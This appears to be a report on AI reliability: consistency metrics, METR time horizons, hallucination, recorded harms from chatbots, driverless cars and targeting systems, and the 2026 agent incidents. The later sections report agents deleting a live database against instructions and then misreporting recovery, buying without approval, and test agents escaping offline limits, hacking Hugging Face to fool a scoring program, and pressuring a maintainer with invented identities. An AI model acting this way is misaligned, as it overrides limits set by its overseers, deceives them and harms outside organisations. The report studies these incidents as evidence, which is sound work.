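A task the agent always solves contributes 1, and so does a task it never solves, because the square of −1 is also 1. A task it solves half the time contributes 0.

Suppose a steady agent always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two. Every task contributes 1, so its consistency is 1. An erratic agent solves each of the ten tasks on 80% of its attempts. Each task contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, so its consistency is 0.36. Both agents are 80% accurate but, as with the two invoice programs, only the steady agent's owner knows which work to give to a person.

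The formula gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails, and a model's score can fall as it learns. If a model that never solved a task starts solving it half the time, the task's contribution falls from 1 to 0. Some of the inconsistency in newer models may therefore come from tasks they have half learned. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggested that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. But a small model that fails the same hard tasks every time would also look consistent.

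Five runs are also too few to measure *p* precisely. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures.

These measures deliberately separate reliability from accuracy. An agent that always solves the same nine tasks out of ten fails a quarter as often as one that always solves the same six, but both have a consistency of 1. Agents' accuracy has risen substantially since 2024, so they fail less often. But the small rise in the overall reliability score means that their remaining failures are still erratic, which makes it hard to leave an agent unsupervised.

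Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tasks.

### What did get better

The most capable model from each company followed the rules best, which supports the view that developers will fix present failures. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, and a single serious violation can cost a company far more than many small ones.

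Better calibration is also useful, but it does not show users which answers to check. An agent that gives 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for its successes and its failures. Separating them requires *discrimination*, meaning higher confidence when the agent is right than when it is wrong. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

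Faulty tests can make agents look worse than they are. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much better calibrated on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks than on the full set of 50. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident.

The findings come from two benchmarks, one with only 26 usable tasks, and the researchers ran each benchmark with one set of supporting software. A language model scored safety and may have made mistakes. The researchers turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it, so the same models could be less consistent in ordinary products. They did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

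### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 independent steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore turn an agent that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually finishes them.

The calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. In practice, an agent that writes faulty code may see the error message and correct the line. If it still makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of success over 100 steps is again about 90%.

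There is some evidence that agents have become better at handling their own mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, compared samples of runs by an early GPT-4 model and a newer one. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had failed. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information themselves.

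Errors can also make further errors more likely. In Laban and colleagues' simulated conversations, models kept relying on their own early wrong answers even after the user had supplied the missing facts. The 37% figure is probably too pessimistic for software with good tests, but it could be too optimistic for months of correspondence in which nobody notices an early misunderstanding.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

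METR's time horizons show how an AI agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve predicts those success rates. The agent itself usually takes much less time.

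At its 50% horizon, a model may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If those mixed results were evenly split between success and failure, its outcome consistency on these tasks would be about 0.67.

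The best evidence that reliability grows with capability comes from time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete at a given success rate. In its 2025 paper, METR found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with every 207.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the gap between the two horizons. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time. If *h* is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

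success rate = 0.5<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The success rate is 80% when *t*/*h* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be roughly a third of the 50% horizon. In this model, progress on long tasks also makes shorter ones more dependable. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of its one-hour tasks, but about 92% of them if its half-life grows to eight hours.

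Ord's prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper. Its horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The fit is worse for newer models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, all from the same set of tasks. The predictions and ratios below follow from those values:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | 80% horizon METR measured | Measured ratio |
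|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.10 |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by only 21 minutes. Capability seems to have grown faster than reliability, but the measurements are too uncertain to prove it. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. If the true value were near the bottom of that range, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be about 0.2, similar to that of the other models.

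### Whether agents settle into a task

One explanation for the low ratios is that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task. Ord adopted this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton's curve includes an extra number, *k*, that is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. He estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A value of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon about 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon, close to the ratios in the table.

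But the same curve can appear even if the failure rate stays constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. The agent completes 65% of one-hour tasks, 48.5% of two-hour tasks and 34% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally difficult, a 65% success rate at one hour would imply only 42% at two hours and 18% at four. The success rate falls more slowly in the mixture because the longer tasks the agent completes are mostly easy ones.

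*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Repeated runs help, because an agent will fail the same tasks each time if their difficulty is the cause, but different ones if the cause is mostly bad luck. Zhao's reanalysis does not clearly support the idea that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, it suggests the opposite, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

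Zhao also cites two findings that qualify the Princeton group's picture of erratic agents. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.4 times shorter than the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding once. It would be four times shorter if the failure rate were constant and the tasks equally difficult. So a good share of the failures on METR's tasks are repeatable, and a company could find them by testing.

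### The limits of METR's measurements

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. To find where an agent's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had relatively few such tasks left for the newest models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

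The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

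The success rates needed for unsupervised work are even harder to measure. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord's original model puts the 99% horizon at about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or roughly ten minutes for Opus 4.6. But two other curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, so the data do not yet show how long an agent can work with only a 1% chance of failure.

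METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Software can score all of them automatically, and Witkin emphasises in *Against the METR graph* that, as METR admits, very few penalise a single mistake. An agent that deletes a file can still pass if it restores the file from a backup, but it may not be able to reverse a mistaken transfer from a customer's bank account.

METR's next major report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, came out on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse when the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

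Tests on real work support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models some of its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that led its capabilities index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This suggests that forecasts based on tidy tasks should not be used to predict when AI will be able to run a research project alone. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because OpenAI's tasks were different.

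Low reliability is less reassuring when someone can keep trying. A firm that lets an agent pay its invoices needs nearly every payment to be right, but a hacker may need to get in only once. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time. The chance would be lower if the agent kept failing for the same reason, or if the target noticed the early attempts and fixed the vulnerability. Even so, an agent that is too unreliable to handle a firm's accounts can still be dangerous. People who fear capable systems therefore have good reason to watch the 50% horizon, while people who worry about misplaced trust need the 99% horizon, which nobody has measured.

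### Why models state falsehoods

Some people regard hallucination as a permanent kind of unreliability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it with ordinary statistics. Some facts are too rare in the training data for a model to learn, and most tests reward the model for guessing.

Birthdays are a good example, because nothing else about a person helps to predict one. A model can learn a celebrity's birthday from thousands of repetitions, but it may see an obscure person's birthday once or never. The number of facts that appear only once also indicates how many are missing, just as a naturalist who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that a model trained only to predict text will get at least about 20% of birthday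 facts wrong.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala derived an earlier lower limit of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It applies even under ideal conditions, so correcting every error in the training data would not remove the problem.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages this. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can answer 60 of them correctly. On each of the other 40, a guess has a one in four chance of being right. Guessing on those 40 gives the model 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones on average, while declining to answer them gives it 60 right and none wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would therefore rank the model higher if it guessed.

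Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests that developers can ignore. In the example, subtracting one point for each wrong answer would leave the guesser with 40 points and the cautious model with 60. With a larger penalty, a model would need to be more confident before guessing. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right answer gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

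The claim that some error is unavoidable applies only to a model that has just learned to predict text and has to produce an answer. Even then, the minimum error rate depends on the kind of fact. It is high for obscure birthdays and close to zero for the capitals of countries, which appear often in text. A product can look the fact up or decline to answer. A program that answered only from a checked list of facts and declined every other question would never hallucinate, but few people would find it useful.

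In practice, it is hard for a model to decline the right questions. Declining at random removes correct answers at the same rate as wrong ones, so the model must be able to tell the two apart, and that ability did not improve on GAIA. This problem may be harder to overcome than the mathematical one.

Measured hallucination rates vary too much for a single figure to describe AI as a whole. In the 2026 test that asked models questions the supplied documents did not answer, one model invented answers about twelve times as often as another. Such questions make invented answers more likely, so the results do not show how often a hospital's or a bank's assistant would invent answers in ordinary use. To find that out, a buyer would have to test the assistant on typical questions and count both wrong answers and refusals, since a developer can reduce either by allowing more of the other.

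## Harms already recorded and what caused them

AI systems in ordinary use have given people dangerous medical advice, invented court cases, misjudged pedestrians in the road and deleted a company's records. Some of these failures happened because the system misread context, and others came from false information, poor engineering or people who trusted an answer without checking it. Much of the harm people do with AI involves no malfunction. The evidence about causes is uneven. Some comes from randomised experiments, which can show that a chatbot fails to improve people's decisions, and some comes from lawsuits, whose claims remain accusations until a court decides them.

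### Medical advice

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with fictional medical cases. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden and severe headache. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge.

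When the models received the whole description directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

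Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also misread context. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

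Participants often failed to use even good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but usually among wrong ones, and participants were poor at telling which to believe. Misread context was therefore one of several causes. A doctor would have asked questions to find the missing symptoms, then said which explanation mattered most.

The participants were role-playing, without the pain or fear of a real emergency, and the models dated from 2024. Newer models would probably do better on their own. But a model's score on medical exam questions poorly predicted how well people did with its help, as did tests in which a second model played the patient. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people to find out whether newer models help the public. Medical training may not solve the problem. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in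 *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, feared that her medicine was affecting her speech in job interviews. In a lawsuit from October 2026, her parents allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, wrote a plan that cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days and at times encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, the New York Times reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. She died about two days after her last dose.

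If the complaint is accurate, the system failed to act on repeated warnings in the conversation that the plan was going wrong. The medical examiner's finding of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy makes the parents' explanation plausible but does not prove it, because such deaths also happen to people who take their medicine. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model is no longer available. No court has ruled on the case.

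OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. One death cannot show whether those people are better or worse off overall. That would require comparing their health with what it would have been if they had used a search engine, waited for an appointment or done nothing.

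### People in distress

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work less reliably in long conversations than in short ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many more messages. This is good evidence because a company facing lawsuits had little reason to exaggerate the problem. It also fits the laboratory tests in which models handled long or gradual conversations poorly.

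Danger can be even harder to recognise when the warning signs are in separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless until they are read alongside an earlier conversation. ChatGPT now keeps short notes on serious safety concerns for a limited time so that later replies can take them into account.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 150,000 and 70,000 people per 100 million weekly users. A bad reply could hurt any of these people, but the estimates don't measure how many ChatGPT has hurt, since many would have been in distress without it.

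The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and that the company put profit ahead of children's safety. In its reply, OpenAI denied that the chatbot had caused his death and said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company also told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Those referrals do not settle the matter, because a system can recommend help many times and still give a dangerous answer later, a failure OpenAI had described that August.

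Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced in its *Case Update* that California had combined many of the suits into one proceeding. The group filed three more suits in October 2026.

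The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. In August 2026, the judge in the joint proceeding was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April 2026, another judge ruled that a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself could continue alongside a related one. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had fed the man's delusions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

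Counting suicides among chatbot users would not show whether chatbots caused them. At the World Health Organization's global rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly 9,000 of every 100 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Evidence about a particular death has to come from the person's conversations with the chatbot and from what else was happening in their life. To measure the effect on users as a whole, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot, and nobody has published such a comparison for suicide.

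Sycophancy also complicates the claim that these are failures to understand context. OpenAI has conceded that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". But the company had already withdrawn an update to the model in April 2025, after concluding that it had given too much weight to users' short-term approval. A model trained for user approval might detect a user's mood correctly and still give a harmful reply because the user liked it. This resembles the boat-racing program that collected points instead of finishing the race. People who fear misdirected competence can therefore cite some of this evidence too.

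### Invented court cases

Many lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents citing court cases that do not exist. Usually, a language model hallucinated the citation and the person who filed it did not look it up. Lawyers also make citation mistakes without AI, but few would invent a whole case by accident, so AI has added a kind of error that was once very rare.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the list grew from 149 cases on 9 June 2025 to 690 on 16 December. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States,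 the software vendor Vaquill reports. The list grew by an average of about three cases a day in the first period and five a day in the second.

The number of fake citations and the chance of catching one have probably both risen, so better detection could explain part of this growth. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because better detection should also have uncovered many cases from 2023 and 2024. But lawyers and judges check the documents in front of them and have little reason to reopen old cases.

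The list also leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings involved AI. In one of the few available measurements, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research tools that look up real documents before answering hallucinated in 17% to 33% of tests. The rate for court filings should be much lower if lawyers check what they cite.

### Driverless cars

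In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. US crash investigators found that its software had reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The backup driver was looking at her phone, and the investigators named this distraction as the probable cause. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car to pull over.

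Both cars misjudged what was happening around them, as Missy Cummings would predict. But human drivers misjudge situations too, and driving is the only area discussed here where researchers can compare the rates directly. The most detailed figures are for Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

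By June 2026, the distance had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The gap varies by type of crash:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 |
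| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving only one vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's own researchers make the comparison, but regulators require the crash reports behind it, and outsiders can download the data. The researchers adjust the human crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. This adjustment is uncertain, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

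Waymo's cars also led to fewer insurance claims than human drivers did over 25.3 million miles, with 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, according to research summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The gap was almost as large when the comparison included only recent human-driven cars with driver-assistance features.

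For injuries in these cities, the evidence is strong that Waymo's system is safer than the drivers it replaces, even though it sometimes misjudges a scene. This also supports the permits that Cummings prefers to a ban. It doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safer than people, because Waymo chooses where to operate, the human rates leave out motorways, and another company's software could be much worse. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison, since American drivers average little more than one per 100 million miles.

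### Software that acts or advises at work

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent made by the coding company Replit. He had told it repeatedly to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data.

Lemkin published parts of the conversation and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, so there is little doubt about what happened. It is less clear whether the agent lost track of the instruction or disregarded it. When Lemkin asked, the agent replied that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text and may not describe the real cause. An ordinary engineering fault also contributed, because nothing prevented the agent from deleting live data.

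In February 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs available for delivery. Operator exceeded its authority by buying a dozen without asking him, for $31.43 including delivery and other charges. OpenAI had designed Operator to request approval before a purchase, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

In March 2024, the news site The Markup found that New York City's official chatbot for businesses was telling landlords they could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and employers that they could take a share of workers' tips. Both are illegal in the city. The questions put to the chatbot were simple, so the problem was more false information than a misreading of anyone's circumstances. It only gave advice, and the reporters did not establish how many landlords or employers followed it.

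No one has published how many similar tasks agents complete without trouble, or how often human assistants do the same damage. These cases show what can go wrong and which controls would have helped, but not whether an office would be safer without the software.

### The Lavender targeting system

The most serious allegation of unreliable AI comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told them that the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that a check of several hundred names had found it wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

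The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

No outside investigator has audited the system, so the officers are the only source for the 10% figure. There is no published error rate for human analysts doing the same work. Some of the reported mistakes happened because the system lacked context, for example when it marked someone who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. But the officers also said that commanders had decided to allow strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, a decision that a perfectly accurate system would not have changed.

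### Why incident counts are not rates

The AI Incident Database collects accounts of harm from news reports and public submissions. By October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents. It might seem that a rising total means AI is becoming more dangerous, but the total depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a product three times as much, each use is half as likely to cause harm, and journalists notice twice the share of harms. The number of recorded harms triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3) even though the product has become safer. Without knowing how much people use the product, nobody can tell this from a real increase in danger.

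Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct for use, media attention and reporting delays, but found that even an elaborate statistical model could not determine the risk. Driverless cars are an exception, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and the state records how far they drive. The database held only 75 incidents for these cars between 2014 and early 2025, with an average delay of 170 days. Each incident had about seven or eight news reports on average, compared with four or five across the whole database, which suggests that journalists follow driverless cars especially closely.

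Abraham and colleagues had no measure of how much people used deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. They had to estimate it from how many people had bookmarked the main open-source tools on a software-sharing site. Bookmark counts don't measure whether, or how often, those people used the tools.

Abraham and colleagues also describe how easily a count can turn into a stronger claim. The database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar conclusion to a "study". They recommend that experts use the available data to judge whether a harm is rare, growing quickly or under control, much as health officials did with incomplete figures during the pandemic. Such a judgement can justify action before anyone knows the exact rate, but it is too rough to show that misread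 context does more harm than fraud, or that either matters more than a possible catastrophe.

### Harm from systems that do what they are told

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate senior colleagues on a video call. The harm happened because the software worked well. Face recognition errors may lead police to arrest innocent people, but accurate face recognition also causes harm when a government uses it to follow its critics, because it may help police punish peaceful protesters.

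More reliable AI would reduce the harm from failures but could increase the harm from systems that work as their users intend, since a more convincing fake voice deceives more people. Anyone who wants to put present harms first therefore needs more than improvements in accuracy and grasp of context. Laws on fraud, privacy and police powers may matter more for the second kind of harm, along with ordinary precautions such as calling a colleague back on a known number before sending money.

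Better use of context could still prevent some misuse. A chatbot that connects a harmless-looking question with an earlier threat can refuse to answer, as OpenAI wants ChatGPT to do. This works only while the developer controls the system, because a criminal who runs an open-source deepfake tool on his own computer can remove any refusals built into it.

The recorded harms justify spending money and attention on present systems. They are weaker evidence that unreliability is the *main* danger, because nobody can add them up and they have several causes that need different remedies. In driving, where there is a good comparison, restricting the most successful system because it sometimes fails would probably lead to more injuries. The case for restriction is much stronger for a city chatbot that told employers to break the law, since the city could have published the correct rules instead.

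### Whether these harms are being corrected

People who put catastrophe first often expect ordinary institutions to correct present failures, and some of the record supports that expectation. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the San Francisco crash. Replit announced that it would separate test databases from live ones. Waymo's injury rate has stayed low as the company has expanded. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, close to the 82% the company reports now.

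OpenAI's improvements are harder to judge. The company removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026, the day after Wan is thought to have died. It also estimated in 2025 that a new version of GPT-5 gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm, and reported in May 2026 that safe responses in long conversations on these subjects had improved by 50%. It did not give the starting rate for the second figure. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the first would leave four times as many unsafe replies. These tests also measure only the chatbot's replies and not their effects on users.

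Elsewhere, correction has been slow or hard to verify. Fake citations still reach courts more than three years after the first well-known case, although judges can punish the people responsible. New York kept its chatbot online after The Markup's report, and a new mayor said only in early 2026 that he planned to shut it down. Nobody outside the Israeli military can check whether Lavender's reported errors continued.

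Correction has worked best when someone outside the company could measure the harm and stop the product, as California could with Cruise. A person on a secret target list can't do either, and commercial pressure on the developer won't help him. Victims of deepfake fraud can at least go to the police, but the software's maker may receive no complaints, because the software did what its customer, the fraudster, wanted.

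## The 2026 agent incidents: misunderstanding or capability?

Most of the harms on record came from products in ordinary use, but in the agent incidents of 2026, AI systems under test went beyond their assignments and attacked real organisations or people. Both sides of the dispute cite these incidents as evidence. People who worry about unreliable systems think the software was unable to follow an instruction, while people who fear catastrophe think it was capable and disregarded one. In the largest incident, the agents often acknowledged in their working notes the limit they were about to cross. But people had also given many of them impossible tasks and left out safeguards that might have stopped them.

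### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had full control of a group of research computers inside OpenAI.

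At OpenAI's request, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, already available to the public.

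Many of these agents had tasks that they could not complete as instructed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But some had read a paper about the test, and they warned the others that the scoring program would also check how each agent got its code. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring program so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program did not make that check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

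### Anthropic's breaches and the British test

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that malicious software published by one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners because it is skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws.

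The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own that month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

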